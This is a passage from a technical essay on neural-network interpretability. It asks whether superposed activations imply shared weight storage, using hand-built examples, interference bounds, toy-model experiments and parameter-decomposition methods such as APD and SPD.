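If only feature {1,2} is present, the activations are (1, 1, 0, 0). The output unit for {1,2} gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. The output units for the four features that share one neuron with {1,2} give 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. The unit for {3,4} gets 0 + 0 − 1 = −1, which the ReLU turns into 0, so only the output for {1,2} is nonzero.

The layer represents six features in four dimensions, so it has activation superposition. But if the items are the six features that the network writes and reads, it has no shared storage. Each feature has two weights for writing, two for reading and one bias on its output unit, and none of these five parameters serves any other feature. Setting a feature's write and read weights to zero stops the network from reporting it, and the other five work exactly as before. (The virtual weights, which combine writing and reading, do connect different features.) Activation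 superposition therefore does not imply shared storage.

The network makes mistakes when two features are present together. With {1,2} and {3,4} both present, all four activations are 1, so all six output units give 1, and four of those are false positives. No readout could fix this, because two other pairs of features, {1,3} with {2,4} and {1,4} with {2,3}, produce the same activations. If the two features share a neuron, as {1,2} and {1,3} do, the activations are (2, 1, 1, 0). The simple readout then gives 2 for each true feature and 1 for two false ones. A more elaborate readout could identify the true features, because no other pair produces these activations.

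These errors arise because the features' contributions add up in the neurons, not because the features share weights. If one removes the weights of {1,3}, the combination of {1,2} and {3,4} still produces the other three false positives.

The same construction extends to larger networks. With 1,000 features, 100 neurons and five neurons for each feature, each neuron responds to 1,000 × 5 / 100 = 50 features on average. The output unit for a feature adds up its five neurons and subtracts 4. There are about 75 million ways to choose five neurons from 100, so every feature can easily have a different set. Two different sets share at most four neurons, so the readout is again exact when one feature is present. If the sets are random, the expected number of false positives per input is about 0.025 when two features are present and about six when five are present. Each feature still has ten weights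 of its own, so neurons can be very polysemantic without any sharing in the weights.

Adler and Shavit (2024) analyse random codes of this kind in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*. They read a feature by averaging over its neurons, which gives at least 1 if the feature is present. With enough neurons and few active features, the average for every absent feature is close to zero, so a threshold of ½ recovers the original list without error.

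### What training does with the same code

The readout in the six-feature network is also a logical AND, because ReLU(hₐ + h_b − 1) is 1 when both values are 1, and 0 when at most one is. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, 2025) uses this formula to compute new features. In its example, the inputs x₃ and x₆ each have a weight of 1 into neurons 4 and 10, and both neurons have a bias of −1, so each neuron computes "x₃ and x₆". Other ANDs are computed by other sets of neurons, and these sets can overlap.

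If each input appears in only one AND, each input weight in this design serves one AND, as in the six-feature network. But each neuron has a single bias, which serves every AND that uses the neuron. The design is therefore fully separable only if biases don't count as storage, and Ramsey and colleagues thought they did.

Adler and colleagues tested whether ordinary training finds such codes. They trained a network with 16 inputs, 16 hidden neurons and one output unit on 30,000 random examples to report whether any of eight ANDs was true. The two inputs of each AND ended up with almost identical weights into the neurons that had positive weights to the output. For instance, x₃ and x₁₁ had positive weights into the same six neurons. Matching each input with the one whose weights were most similar in absolute size almost always recovered the whole formula, provided the network had trained on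 enough data.

The trained network is a mixed case. Its input weights are close to the separable design, at least in these positive neurons. But neuron 4 responds to four different ANDs and has only one weight to the output unit, so all four share that weight. The remaining neurons have negative output weights and respond when one input of a pair is present without its partner, which counts as evidence that the formula is false. Shared and separable weights can therefore exist in different layers of one network, and classifying the network as a whole can hide this difference.

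### One unit and one weight per feature

A simple network with neither kind of superposition has four features, each with its own input unit and output unit connected by a weight of 1. All other weights are zero because there is nothing for them to store. Removing any one of the four nonzero weights removes only one feature from the output.

The same plan works for a network that computes the eight ANDs, with one hidden neuron for each. The neuron for "x₃ and x₁₁" has a weight of 1 from each of those inputs, a bias of −1 and a weight of 1 to the output unit. The network outputs "true" if the output unit's total is above zero. Each AND uses four numbers, for a total of 32, and no two ANDs share a number.

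The trained network could have given each AND its own neuron, since it had 16 neurons for eight ANDs. Instead, it learned overlapping codes, which made its neurons polysemantic. Adler and colleagues suggest, but have not proved, that training is more likely to end at overlapping codes because there are many more ways to arrange them than to give each AND its own neuron.

### Copying between two packed layers

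The last network has both kinds. It consists of two layers of four neurons, each of which represents the same six features on the same six pairs of neurons. The weights between the layers have to carry each feature across. Let W be the six-feature network's write matrix, which has a row for each neuron and a column for each feature. Multiplying it by its own transpose gives the matrix

WWᵀ = [3 1 1 1; 1 3 1 1; 1 1 3 1; 1 1 1 3]

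The second layer computes ReLU(½WWᵀh − 1), where h is the list of activations in the first layer. If feature {1,2} is present, h is (1, 1, 0, 0) and ½WWᵀh is (2, 2, 1, 1). Subtracting 1 gives (1, 1, 0, 0), an exact copy of h. The other five features work the same way.

Both layers represent six features in four dimensions, so both have activation superposition. Features also share the diagonal weights. The weight from neuron 1 to neuron 1 is 3 because features {1,2}, {1,3} and {1,4} each contribute 1, and changing it disturbs all three. Each off-diagonal weight is 1 because only one feature uses both of the neurons it connects.

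The sharing also occurs without the formula. A simpler way to copy the layer is to connect each neuron to its counterpart with a weight of 1 and leave out all other connections. Each of the four weights then carries three features, so all the nonzero weights are shared.

Adler and Shavit use a general form of this construction to move superposed features between layers. Their matrix is a product, T = CPD. D estimates each feature by averaging over its neurons, P rearranges the features, and C writes them back to neurons. C and D are large because one dimension of each equals the number of features, but the finished network contains only T, which has as many rows and columns as there are neurons. When P leaves every feature in place, the four-neuron version of T is ½WWᵀ. In Adler and Shavit's larger networks, the interference on each neuron is less than ¼, and a few further steps remove it.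 In the four-neuron network, the interference is exactly 1 on every neuron, so a bias of −1 is enough to remove it.

Rearranging the features produces more thorough sharing. Suppose the second layer should exchange {1,2} and {3,4} and leave the other four features alone. The same recipe gives

T = [1 0 1 1; 0 1 1 1; 1 1 1 0; 1 1 0 1]

again with a bias of −1. For {1,2} the sums are (1, 1, 2, 2), which become (0, 0, 1, 1), the code for {3,4}. Twelve of the 16 weights are nonzero, and each of them serves exactly two features. The weight from neuron 3 to neuron 1, for example, helps to keep {1,3} in place and to turn {3,4} into {1,2}.

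Deletion by subtraction works less well here than it did for the walnut. In the copying network, subtracting the contribution of {1,2} from ½WWᵀ silences that feature and leaves {3,4} intact, but the output units for the four features that share a neuron with {1,2} now respond at half strength. For example, {1,3} now arrives as (½, 0, 1, 0).

No purely linear layer could do better, because the six patterns are linearly dependent. The pattern for {1,2} equals {1,3} plus {2,4} minus {3,4}, so a linear layer that copies those three features must also copy {1,2}. A ReLU removes this obstacle. We can take the simple copying network, which has one weight of 1 per neuron and no bias, and add a weight of −1 from neuron 1 to neuron 2 and another from neuron 2 to neuron 1. If {1,2} is present, each of the two neurons receives 1 − 1 = 0 and the feature disappears. Every other feature activates at most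 one of these two neurons in the first layer, so the added weights can only push the other neuron below zero, and the ReLU resets it to 0, its correct value. The layer therefore copies the other five features exactly. This edit deletes a single feature from shared weights even where subtraction fails, but it does so by adding weights that block the feature, and the weights that store it stay in place.

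### Which list of features and items

A critic could object that the fruit memory combines monosemantic units with shared weights only because the units and weights are judged against different lists of features. Its units are monosemantic for microfeatures such as red, but its weights are shared between whole fruits. If whole fruits are the features, the edible unit is polysemantic because it responds to both cherries and walnuts. If microfeatures are used for the weights too, the weights are not shared, because each one stores a single link between microfeatures, such as the link from red to juicy.

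Connectionists used both levels of description. Hinton and colleagues describe connections as "microinferences" between microfeatures, and in the same passage they say that each connection helps store many patterns.

The objection shows that the fruit memory combines monosemantic units with shared weights only if items may be coarser than features. This is reasonable to allow, since an item such as "walnuts are crunchy" is a relation between properties, and few people would expect one unit to stand for all of it. But anyone who claims this combination should list both the items and the features. The objection does not affect the claim that weights can be shared without activation superposition. If fruits serve as both the items and the features, each layer represents two fruits in four dimensions with patterns at right angles, so there is no activation superposition, yet every weight is still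 shared.

It would be neater to have a unit for each item and weights that the items share, but a single layer cannot provide this. Suppose the fruit memory's output units were "cherry" and "walnut", with only the correct one active for each fruit. Such outputs are called one-hot. The weights could be

cherry: ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼

walnut: ¼, −¼, ¼, −¼

This network recognises both fruits perfectly. It also looks like shared storage, because both fruits use all four input units. But each fruit has a row of weights to itself, and setting the walnut's row to zero removes the walnut and leaves the cherry alone. The fruits share input units and no weights. If the inputs were one-hot instead, each fruit would have its own column. Items can share the weights of a single layer only if they also share units at both ends. (Network A, by contrast, had one output unit for all its propositions, so they all shared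 its row.)

With more layers, one-hot outputs no longer guarantee separate weights. Placing the copying network between the write weights and the read weights of the six-feature network gives a network with one input and one output unit per feature, but with shared weights in the middle. The neurons on either side of those shared weights are polysemantic, so this is not a clean example of shared weights without polysemantic neurons either.

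Whether the six-feature network counts as having superposition also depends on which features are listed. One could describe its hidden layer with four features, the first being "{1,2}, {1,3} or {1,4} is present", which neuron 1 detects. The layer then has four features in four dimensions and no superposition. In any network, both kinds of superposition disappear if each neuron counts as a feature and each connection as an item. A list that can be chosen this freely therefore cannot establish whether a network has superposition.

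Something outside the layer has to determine which features to count. In the six-feature network, the task does this, because its inputs and outputs both come in six kinds. A trained network usually has no such guide. *Toy Models of Superposition*, by Elhage and colleagues, uses one possible standard, which counts a property as a feature if a sufficiently large network would give it its own neuron. The eight ANDs are a reason for caution about that standard, because the network that Adler and colleagues trained had twice as many neurons as it needed to give each AND its own, and it still mixed the ANDs.

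## Mathematical results on when one kind forces the other

Olah and colleagues make the strongest argument against independence. They claim that when two layers both hold features in superposition, the weights between those features must be in superposition too. They call their note very preliminary and have low confidence in everything in it. For virtual weights, however, the claim follows from linear algebra whenever the second layer needs each feature separately. It does not extend to the weights that a network stores.

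### Too many features for separate connections

Suppose n features pass through a layer of d neurons, where n is greater than d, and each feature should come out unchanged. A matrix A writes the features into the neurons and a matrix B reads them out, so the virtual weights form the n × n matrix U = BA. Ideally, U would be the identity matrix, with 1 for each feature's connection to itself and 0 everywhere else. But the rank of U, the number of independent directions in its output, is at most d because the features pass through only d neurons. The identity matrix has rank n, so U cannot equal it.

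The same reasoning shows how far U must be from the identity. Because U has rank at most d, it sends at least n − d mutually perpendicular directions to zero. The identity leaves those directions unchanged, so U is off by one unit in each, and its squared error, summed over all entries, is at least n − d. For three colours in two dimensions the minimum is 1, and a matrix with 2/3 on the diagonal and −1/3 elsewhere achieves it.

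This does not prove that interference exists, because a network can also reach the minimum by dropping n − d features and representing the rest perfectly. Requiring every diagonal entry to be 1, so that the readout recovers each feature at full strength, excludes that case. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, prove that the squares of the off-diagonal entries, which represent interference, then add up to at least n(n − d)/d. The diagonal sums to n, and in a matrix of rank at most d, the squares of all the entries must add up to at least the square of that sum divided by d, or n²/d. The squared diagonal entries contribute n, so the squared off-diagonal entries must contribute at least n²/d − n, which equals n(n − d)/d. For the colours the bound is 1.5, and the six off-diagonal entries of −0.5 meet it exactly.

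There are n(n − 1) off-diagonal entries, so at least one has an absolute value of √((n − d)/(d(n − 1))) or more. The Welch bound on overlaps between feature directions therefore also applies to virtual weights, even if the network reads and writes features along different directions. For 100 features in 20 dimensions, the bound is √(80/(20 × 99)), or about 0.20, so at least one feature must leak at least a fifth of its strength into the readout of another. Raising the number of features to 1,000 increases the bound only to 0.22.

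The Welch bound applies only when each readout is at full strength. Borobia and colleagues take the three colour directions and shrink the readouts to 1/10, 1/20 and 1/20 of their usual size. This lowers the largest interference to 1/20, far below the Welch value of 1/2, but it also shrinks the signals. Rescaling each readout to full strength brings the largest interference back to 1/2.

For the six-feature network, with the features in the order {1,2}, {1,3}, {1,4}, {2,3}, {2,4}, {3,4}, the virtual weights before the bias are

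U = [2 1 1 1 1 0; 1 2 1 1 0 1; 1 1 2 0 1 1; 1 1 0 2 1 1; 1 0 1 1 2 1; 0 1 1 1 1 2]

The diagonal entries are 2, and 24 of the 30 off-diagonal entries are 1. Halving the matrix makes the diagonal entries 1 and leaves 24 interference weights of ½, whose squares add up to 6. The minimum for six features in four dimensions is 3, which a different readout achieves with the same feature directions. To read {1,2}, for example, it gives the four neurons weights of ½, ½, −¼ and −¼. This produces 1 for {1,2}, ¼ for each of the four features that share a neuron with it, and −½ for {3,4}.

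With either readout, the network unavoidably has interference weights, although each stored weight is still used for only one feature. This supports Olah and colleagues' claim for virtual weights but not for shared storage.

Even for virtual weights, the proof assumes that the next layer needs all n features separately. If it needs only the amount of red minus the amount of green, reading the two-dimensional colour layer along (1, −1/√3) gives 1 for red, −1 for green and 0 for blue, with no interference. More generally, d neurons can implement the desired matrix of connections between features exactly if its rank is d or less.

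### What a ReLU and a bias can suppress

Interference weights need not cause errors in the output. Borobia and colleagues distinguish recovering the strength of each feature from recovering only which features are present. When n exceeds d, no linear readout can recover the strengths exactly. It can still be possible to identify exactly which features are present, because the readouts only have to fall on the correct side of a threshold.

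Ivanitskiy and colleagues study this second problem for features that are either 0 or 1, using the readout ReLU(WᵀWx + b). In one of their examples, 50 features share 25 dimensions, and every pair of directions has an overlap of 1/7 or −1/7. If one feature is present, the readout for each absent feature is 1/7 or −1/7 before the bias is added, so a bias of −1/7 removes all the interference. If k features are present, the readout before the bias can be as high as k/7 for an absent feature and as low as 1 − (k − 1)/7 for a present one. A bias can separate the two in every case only if k/7 < 1 − (k − 1)/7, which holds for up to three features.

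A ReLU and a bias can still recover inputs with more active features, because positive and negative overlaps partly cancel. In the same 25 dimensions, Ivanitskiy and colleagues show a set of six features that a bias of −6/7 recovers. They prove that, for suitable feature directions, this method can recover every combination of up to roughly √d active features. If the active features are random, it almost always works for up to roughly d/log n. With 10,000 neurons and a million features, these numbers are about 100 and 700, ignoring constant factors.

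In the worst case, a more powerful decoder needs less width. Shi and colleagues report that recovering k active features by sparse optimization, which searches for a small set of features that explains the activations, requires a width proportional to k, up to a logarithmic factor. A single linear map that works for every combination of features needs a width nearly proportional to k².

None of these decoders changes the virtual weights, so a researcher who multiplies out the matrices will still find connections between unrelated features, including ones whose effects the bias and ReLU always remove.

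### Counting the stored weights

The argument that features must sometimes share stored weights is based on counting. Suppose each link carries one feature from k neurons in one layer to k neurons in the next, using all k² weights between them. Two layers of d neurons have d² weights between them, so if nk² exceeds d², at least two of n links must share a weight. The four-neuron copying network would need 6 × 4 = 24 separate weights but has only 16. With 100 neurons per layer and five neurons per feature, links must share weights once there are more than 400 of them. At 1,000 links, the average weight serves 2.5 features.

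Since 400 is well above 100, the count leaves room for two superposed layers with no shared weights between them. Twelve neurons per layer are enough. Divide them into three groups of four, and give every pair of neurons within a group its own feature, which makes 18 features in 12 neurons. The six pairs in each group form three couples:

1. {1,2} and {3,4}
2. {1,3} and {2,4}
3. {1,4} and {2,3}

The second layer has the same layout. A feature from couple c of group g moves to couple g of group c, and keeps its place as the first or second pair. Each of its two first-layer neurons connects to each of its two second-layer neurons with a weight of 1. All other weights are zero, and every second-layer neuron has a bias of −1.

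Suppose only feature {1,2} in group 2 is present. It belongs to couple 1, so it should become {1,3} in group 1. Those two neurons each receive 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. The old neurons' weights for their other features deliver 1 to every neuron in groups 2 and 3, which the bias cancels. The remaining two neurons in group 1 receive nothing. By symmetry, the other 17 features work the same way.

The links use 72 of the 144 weights, and no weight serves two features. Setting one feature's four weights to zero removes its output without affecting any other feature that appears alone. Each bias serves three features, so the features do share some storage if biases count. But two layers can both be in superposition without their features sharing connections.

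### One weight doing two jobs

Counting can show that two links use the same weight, but not how they divide it. In Olah and colleagues' doubling example, one weight of 2 serves two opposite features, and each feature needs the whole weight. If half were assigned to each, deleting the first feature's half would leave a weight of 1, which copies the second feature without doubling it.

The virtual weights in this example are 2 from each feature to itself and −2 from each to the other. The interference is as strong as the signal, but the ReLU removes it whenever only one feature is present and positive. Shared storage can therefore be exact, and it can take less space than storing the items separately.

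The shared weight of 2 is a problem for methods that try to recover ideal weights from a compressed network. Compressed sensing, which reconstructs a long list of mostly zero values from a few measurements, requires each measurement to be a sum, and the shared weight is not the sum of the two weights it replaces. One could instead treat the shared weight as one mechanism that happens to serve two features. Olah and colleagues find this less natural when the features' directions are not exactly opposite, because the features then share their weights only partly and need different values.

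### Changing the basis

Whether items share weights can also depend on the coordinates used to describe a layer. As with word embeddings, one can rotate a linear layer's activations without changing the function, provided the weights on either side are adjusted to match. If A and B are the weight matrices before and after the layer, then (BRᵀ)(RA) = BA for any rotation R.

Suppose two features each have their own neuron, and the next layer computes 0.71 times their sum and 0.71 times their difference. The neurons are monosemantic, and all four outgoing weights are nonzero. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees puts the scaled sum in one neuron and the scaled difference in the other. The neurons are now polysemantic, and only two outgoing weights are nonzero. In a linear space, monosemantic neurons with dense weights, or polysemantic neurons with sparse ones, are therefore easy to find and may reflect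 only the choice of axes.

This objection applies to the fruit memory. The cherry and walnut inputs are at right angles to each other, and so are their outputs. If the axes are aligned with those patterns, the memory needs only two nonzero weights, one for each fruit, and the sharing disappears. One reply is that the memory's units have fixed meanings, such as "red" and "juicy", so its axes are not arbitrary. In another example, no rotation removes the sharing.

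An apple can replace the walnut in this example. It is round, red and smooth but not small, and edible, juicy and crunchy but not spicy. The delta rule finds weights y₁uᵀ + y₂vᵀ that recall both the cherry and the apple exactly. The overlap between the two terms, which is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries, is (y₁ · y₂)(u · v) = 2 × (−1/6) = −1/3. Rotating the inputs and outputs does not change this number. It would be zero if the two fruits used separate weights in some rotated basis, so they share at least one weight in every such basis. There are still only two fruits, or four microfeatures, in four dimensions, so the memory has shared storage without activation superposition.

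In the six-feature network, each feature has its own column of write weights and its own row of read weights. Rotating the hidden layer mixes the weights within each column and row, but it doesn't mix weights from different features. In every rotated basis, the network therefore has activation superposition without shared weights.

The overlap test also gives a version of the counting argument that does not depend on the axes. The d × d matrices form a d²-dimensional space, so at most d² links can have zero overlap with one another, or 10,000 links for layers of 100 neurons each. With more links, some must share weights however one rotates the layers.

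Rotation changes some properties of a network and preserves others:

| Property | Preserved by rotating a linear layer? |
|---|---|
| More features than dimensions | Yes |
| Dot products between feature directions | Yes |
| Virtual weights, including interference weights | Yes |
| Polysemantic neurons | No |
| Sparsity of the stored weights | No |
| Which stored weights two items share | No |

A transformation that stretches the space as well as rotating it can change the dot products between feature directions. If the adjacent weights undo the transformation, the number of features, the number of dimensions and the virtual weights stay the same.

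A basis is privileged if something in the network treats its axes differently from other directions. A ReLU privileges the neuron axes. For example, it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating (1, −1) by 45 degrees first gives (0, −1.41), which the ReLU turns into (0, 0), and rotating back still gives (0, 0). Neurons with a ReLU can be reordered or rescaled by positive factors without changing what the network can compute, but they cannot be freely rotated. Claims about individual neurons and weights therefore mean more in such layers than in a transformer's residual stream.

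### Computing with superposed features

The results so far mostly concern storing features or moving them unchanged. Networks also compute new features from old ones, which places heavier demands on the weights. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that computes the AND of every pair of m features, with a small error, using one hidden layer of roughly m^(2/3) neurons, ignoring logarithmic factors. It works even if the input features are themselves in superposition. With extra layers to correct errors, a network of width d can emulate sparse logical circuits of width about d^1.5, at any depth that grows polynomially with d.

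*Compressed Computation* (2025) explains the saving in terms of weights. If few inputs are active at once, the network can reuse the same weights for unrelated calculations. With 1,000 features, there are 499,500 pairs, each with its own AND. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the construction would need about 100 neurons, with 100,000 weights connecting the 1,000 inputs to them. The ANDs outnumber both the neurons and these weights, so the hidden layer must have activation superposition and the ANDs must share input weights. This holds even if each of the original 1,000 features has its own input unit.

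Adler and Shavit show that if changing only a network's weights can make it perform any of N tasks, specifying those weights takes at least log₂ N bits. There are 1,000! ways to rearrange 1,000 features, so a network that can be set to perform any of them needs at least about 8,530 bits. If all the information is in one square matrix of four-bit weights, the matrix needs at least 2,133 weights, so the layer needs at least 47 neurons.

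Rearranging n features, or computing an arbitrary list of n pairwise ANDs, generally requires on the order of n log n bits of weights. With square weight matrices and a fixed number of bits per weight, this takes on the order of √(n log n) neurons. Representing n features without computing them can take as few as log n neurons. Adler and Shavit also construct networks that perform these tasks without error using on the order of √n · log n neurons, if the number of active inputs stays below a fixed limit. The number of neurons needed grows exponentially with that limit.

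Hänni and colleagues' network does not violate this lower bound, although it uses 100 neurons for half a million ANDs and √n alone is about 700. The bound applies to a network whose weights can be set for any list of ANDs, while theirs computes one fixed list. The ANDs also remain packed in the hidden activations until separate readouts extract them, and those readouts are not included in the 100 neurons.

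Adler and Shavit's lower bound holds whether or not the inputs and outputs are in superposition, and it does not force features to share weights. For the 1,000 rearranged features, it requires more than two weights per feature, enough for each to have its own. Their constructions do share weights, but the average number of features per weight stays bounded as the network grows. Each feature uses on the order of log n neurons, so n links need on the order of n(log n)² weights, and the matrix has about that many.

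How much sharing is useful depends on the task. Adler and Shavit give each output its own set of neurons when each input appears in only a few ANDs. When an input appears in many ANDs, they recommend giving the input a reusable code instead, so that the same weights serve all of those ANDs.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, ask how many dimensions a layer needs if each AND of two features has its own readout unit. They assign random directions to m features, of which a random k are active. To test whether features i and j are both active, a unit takes the dot product of the activations with the sum of the two features' directions and compares it with a threshold. The dot product is near 2 if both features are active, near 1 if only one is, and near 0 if neither is.

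For a million features with ten active, there are about 500 billion possible ANDs. Li and colleagues' leading-order formulas give the following approximate widths:

| Requirement | Threshold at 1.5 | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The expected number of errors approaches zero | 2,600 | 1,500 |
| All outputs are correct with high probability | 2,200 | 1,400 |

The best threshold is above 1.5 because pairs with only one active feature far outnumber pairs with two. The first requirement is stricter because errors cluster. If interference makes one feature read too high, many of the ANDs involving it can fail at once.

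This arrangement resembles the six-feature network but is much larger. Its activations are heavily superposed, but each AND has its own readout weights, which no other AND uses. It therefore needs 500 billion readout units. Adler and Shavit's networks avoid needing so many by also packing the outputs into a small layer, and they merge the readout weights into matrices that the features share.

Apollo Research's *Circuits in Superposition* extends the theory from logic gates to whole neural networks stored inside a larger one. It concludes that the number of small networks that fit depends on their total number of parameters, not their number of neurons. A follow-up, *Circuits in Superposition 2*, corrects the calculation for networks with several layers, where errors grew too quickly, and proposes a modified construction.

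*Rotations in Superposition* tests this framework with handwritten weights for many small circuits, each of which rotates a two-dimensional input feature under certain conditions. According to a comment on the post, the updated framework works when T(d/D)² is below 0.004, where T is the number of small circuits, d their width and D the width of the large network. The small circuits can then have more neurons in total than the large network only if D is more than 250 times d, which the comment says allowed little superposition in networks small enough to run on a laptop. T(d/D)² is also the ratio of the small circuits' total weights to the large network's. Below 0.004, the circuits would have less than 0.4% as many weights as the large network, so the number of weights alone would not force them to share any.

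## Experiments on small networks with known features

Networks with hand-set weights can show that a combination is possible, but not whether training produces it. Researchers therefore train small networks on artificial data built from features they chose, then check the weights and activations against those features. In most of these experiments, training determines whether the activations are superposed, but the choice of connections before training determines which features can share a weight.

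### The 2022 toy models

Elhage and colleagues introduced the standard design in 2022. Each input is a list of n features, each of which is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. A matrix W squeezes the features into m dimensions, and its transpose reads them back:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Training minimises the squared difference between x and x′, weighted by the importance of each feature.

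Without the ReLU, the network keeps the m most important features at right angles and drops the rest, however rare the features are. With the ReLU, it does the same if every feature is always present. As features become rarer, it stores extra ones, first by putting pairs of features in opposite directions along one dimension, and later by arranging them in triangles, pentagons and other regular shapes. Over a wide range of sparsity, networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions stored about 60 features, or about half a dimension per feature.

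These networks have interference weights, which can make them vulnerable to attack even if the ReLU suppresses the interference on ordinary inputs. An attacker can change many input features slightly so that the small false signals add up in one output. Elhage and colleagues limited such changes to a tenth of the average input's size and found that vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed.

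The hidden layer of this design is linear, so its axes are arbitrary. To study individual neurons, Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer and trained networks with ten features and five neurons. As features became rarer, the neurons shifted from monosemantic to polysemantic. When features were each present on 4% of inputs or fewer, each feature corresponded to a pair of neurons. Five neurons form exactly ten pairs, so this is the code of the handwritten six-feature network, scaled up slightly. Elhage and colleagues trained 1,000 networks at each setting and showed the best one, but they say typical solutions were often similar.

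This trained network has activation superposition but no shared storage, if we count the features as the items stored in the weights. Training produced only the superposition. The features would have separate weights whatever training did, because each has its own input unit and therefore its own column of W.

### Computing absolute values

Elhage and colleagues also trained networks to compute the absolute value of each feature, which could now be negative. Computing one absolute value takes two neurons, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and a network with three features and six neurons learned this solution. They then gave a network 100 features and only 40 neurons, enough for 20 features if none share neurons. When the features were sparse enough, the network represented more features than it had neurons, and many neurons helped compute several absolute values.

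In one recurring pattern, two features share a neuron unequally. Feature a has an input weight of 2 and an output weight of ½, while feature b has an input weight of −½ and an output weight of 2. If a is 1, the neuron's activation is 2, which gives the correct output of 1 for a but a false output of 4 for b. If b is −1, the activation is ½, which gives the correct output of 1 for b and a false output of ¼ for a. Another neuron corrects the larger error by strongly inhibiting b's output when a is positive, and the final ReLU turns the negative result into zero.

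The inhibiting neuron's weights are hard to assign to either function because they carry a signal from a to b, but only to stop a from interfering with b. They therefore don't fit naturally into a list with one entry per absolute value.

### Interference weights across training runs

Olah and colleagues returned to the original design in 2025 to study its virtual weights. They treat the network as a set of small circuits that each copy one feature through a shared bottleneck. Their simplest network has 20 dimensions and 100 features, each present on 2% of inputs. Its 2,000 stored weights produce 10,000 virtual weights. The task requires the 100 "real" weights that connect a feature to itself, and the other 9,900 would ideally be zero.

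They trained two such networks from different random seeds and compared the virtual weights. The real weights were clearly positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. They had stopped training early because this matched their earlier observations of a language model more closely. With longer training, the real weights in the two networks agreed perfectly. The interference weights became more regular but still disagreed. So for independent features, the task determines the real weights, but which features interfere is largely due to chance.

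In this network, looking for large weights would find most of the real ones. Olah and colleagues wanted an example where that fails, as it had in the language model. They trained a network with 128 features in 16 dimensions to compute ReLU(Ax + v) instead of copying its input. The random matrix A connects features only within eight blocks of 16, and about a tenth of the possible connections within each block are nonzero, which gives roughly 200 real connections among 16,384 virtual weights. After training, the real and interference weights overlapped in size, so no cutoff could separate them.

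Shared storage is easy to find in this network if each real connection counts as an item. All connections from one feature use the same 16 weights into the hidden layer, and about half of the features should have two or more such connections. But if each feature counts as an item, those 16 weights belong to a single item.

### Two definitions of an interference weight

Olah and colleagues define interference weights in two ways. In the first, interference is the difference between a virtual weight and its ideal value, the value the connection would have without superposition. The second is based on how much the network's loss, or average error, changes when a single virtual weight is set to zero. In their tests, they counted a weight as real if removing it raised the loss by more than 0.0001.

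The two definitions can give different results. Suppose a connection should have a weight of 1 but training leaves it at 0.8. Under the first definition, the weight contains −0.2 of interference. Under the second, the whole weight is real, because removing it would make the network worse. The first definition is suited to reconstructing a larger network without superposition, and the second to finding which connections help the existing network.

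Both require a lot of computation because the number of virtual weights grows with the square of the number of features. Olah and colleagues therefore tested substitutes that require less, such as the size of a weight or its average effect. These looked more promising for finding the connections that reduce the loss most than for finding every real connection.

Olah and colleagues warn that their note is preliminary, and this applies to these experiments too. They searched for settings that would make the real and interference weights overlap, and the settings they found lost some of the properties they wanted when training ran to convergence. The experiment shows that such overlap can happen, but not how often. Neither definition shows whether features share stored weights, because both apply to connections that the stored weights produce together.

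### Dividing the stored weights

Parameter decomposition works on the stored weights directly. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, treat all the weights of a network as one long vector and look for parameter components, smaller contributions that add up to it. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), has three requirements:

- The components must be faithful, so they must add up to the original weights.
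- They must be minimal, so each input should need as few of them as possible.
- They must be simple, so each should involve few layers and have low rank in each layer.

APD starts with a chosen number of components and trains them as follows:

1. It penalises any difference between the sum of the components and the original weights.
2. It runs the original network on an input and uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output.
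3. It keeps only the components with the largest estimates, runs the network with those alone, and penalises any difference from the original output.
4. It penalises those active components for having a high rank, using a measure based on the strength with which each matrix acts along its independent directions.

Braun and colleagues tested APD on the 2022 design with five features in two dimensions and with 40 features in ten. In both cases, APD found one component per feature. Each component pointed in almost the same direction as one column of W, with average cosine similarities of 0.998 and 0.996 (1 means identical directions), but the components were only 89% and 94% as long as the columns. The smaller network was difficult to decompose and required a change to the method. Standard matrix decompositions such as singular value decomposition could not have found all these components, because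 they produce no more components than the matrix's rank, which is two for the smaller network.

Braun and colleagues then trained a network with 50 neurons to compute xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ) for 100 inputs, a task they call compressed computation. A fixed random matrix maps the inputs to a residual stream of 1,000 dimensions, which the neurons read from and write to. APD found a component for each of the 100 functions. Removing half of the components hardly changed the output if the components for the active inputs remained, but caused large errors if those were removed. Some components also computed part of a second function. When they divided the 50 neurons between two layers, the components spanned both layers, and more of them combined two functions.

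### Does one component per feature mean separate weights?

Finding one component per feature shows that the features can be separated, but they may still share weights. The fruit memory has two natural components, the cherry's contribution and the walnut's. They add up to the full matrix, each has rank one, and recalling either fruit requires only its own component, so they meet all three of APD's requirements. Yet each component uses all 16 weights.

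The network with five features in two dimensions passes a stricter test because its components hardly overlap. Each component is close to zero outside one column of W, and removing a column removes one feature without affecting the other four. Like the handwritten six-feature network, this trained network has separable weights but polysemantic activations, since its hidden layer represents features in superposition.

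However, it is weak evidence about which solutions training tends to produce, because the wiring again gives each feature its own column. The decomposition adds evidence that APD can recover these columns without prior information about them.

The compressed-computation network is less clear-cut. Each input is spread over all 1,000 dimensions of the residual stream, so a single weight from the stream to a neuron helps carry many inputs. But 100 random directions in 1,000 dimensions are nearly at right angles, with typical overlaps of about 0.03. In coordinates aligned with those directions, each input has almost its own column of the weight matrix. Much of this sharing therefore depends on the choice of axes, as in the rotated examples.

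### A method based on random removal

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaced APD's gradient estimates with a more direct test. Its method, SPD, divides each weight matrix into rank-one pieces. For every input, a small auxiliary network predicts each piece's importance on a scale from 0 to 1. SPD then multiplies each piece by a random number between its predicted importance and 1, and penalises any resulting change in the output. It also penalises high predicted importance. A piece can therefore get a low predicted importance only if the network works without it, even when other unimportant pieces are partly or wholly missing.

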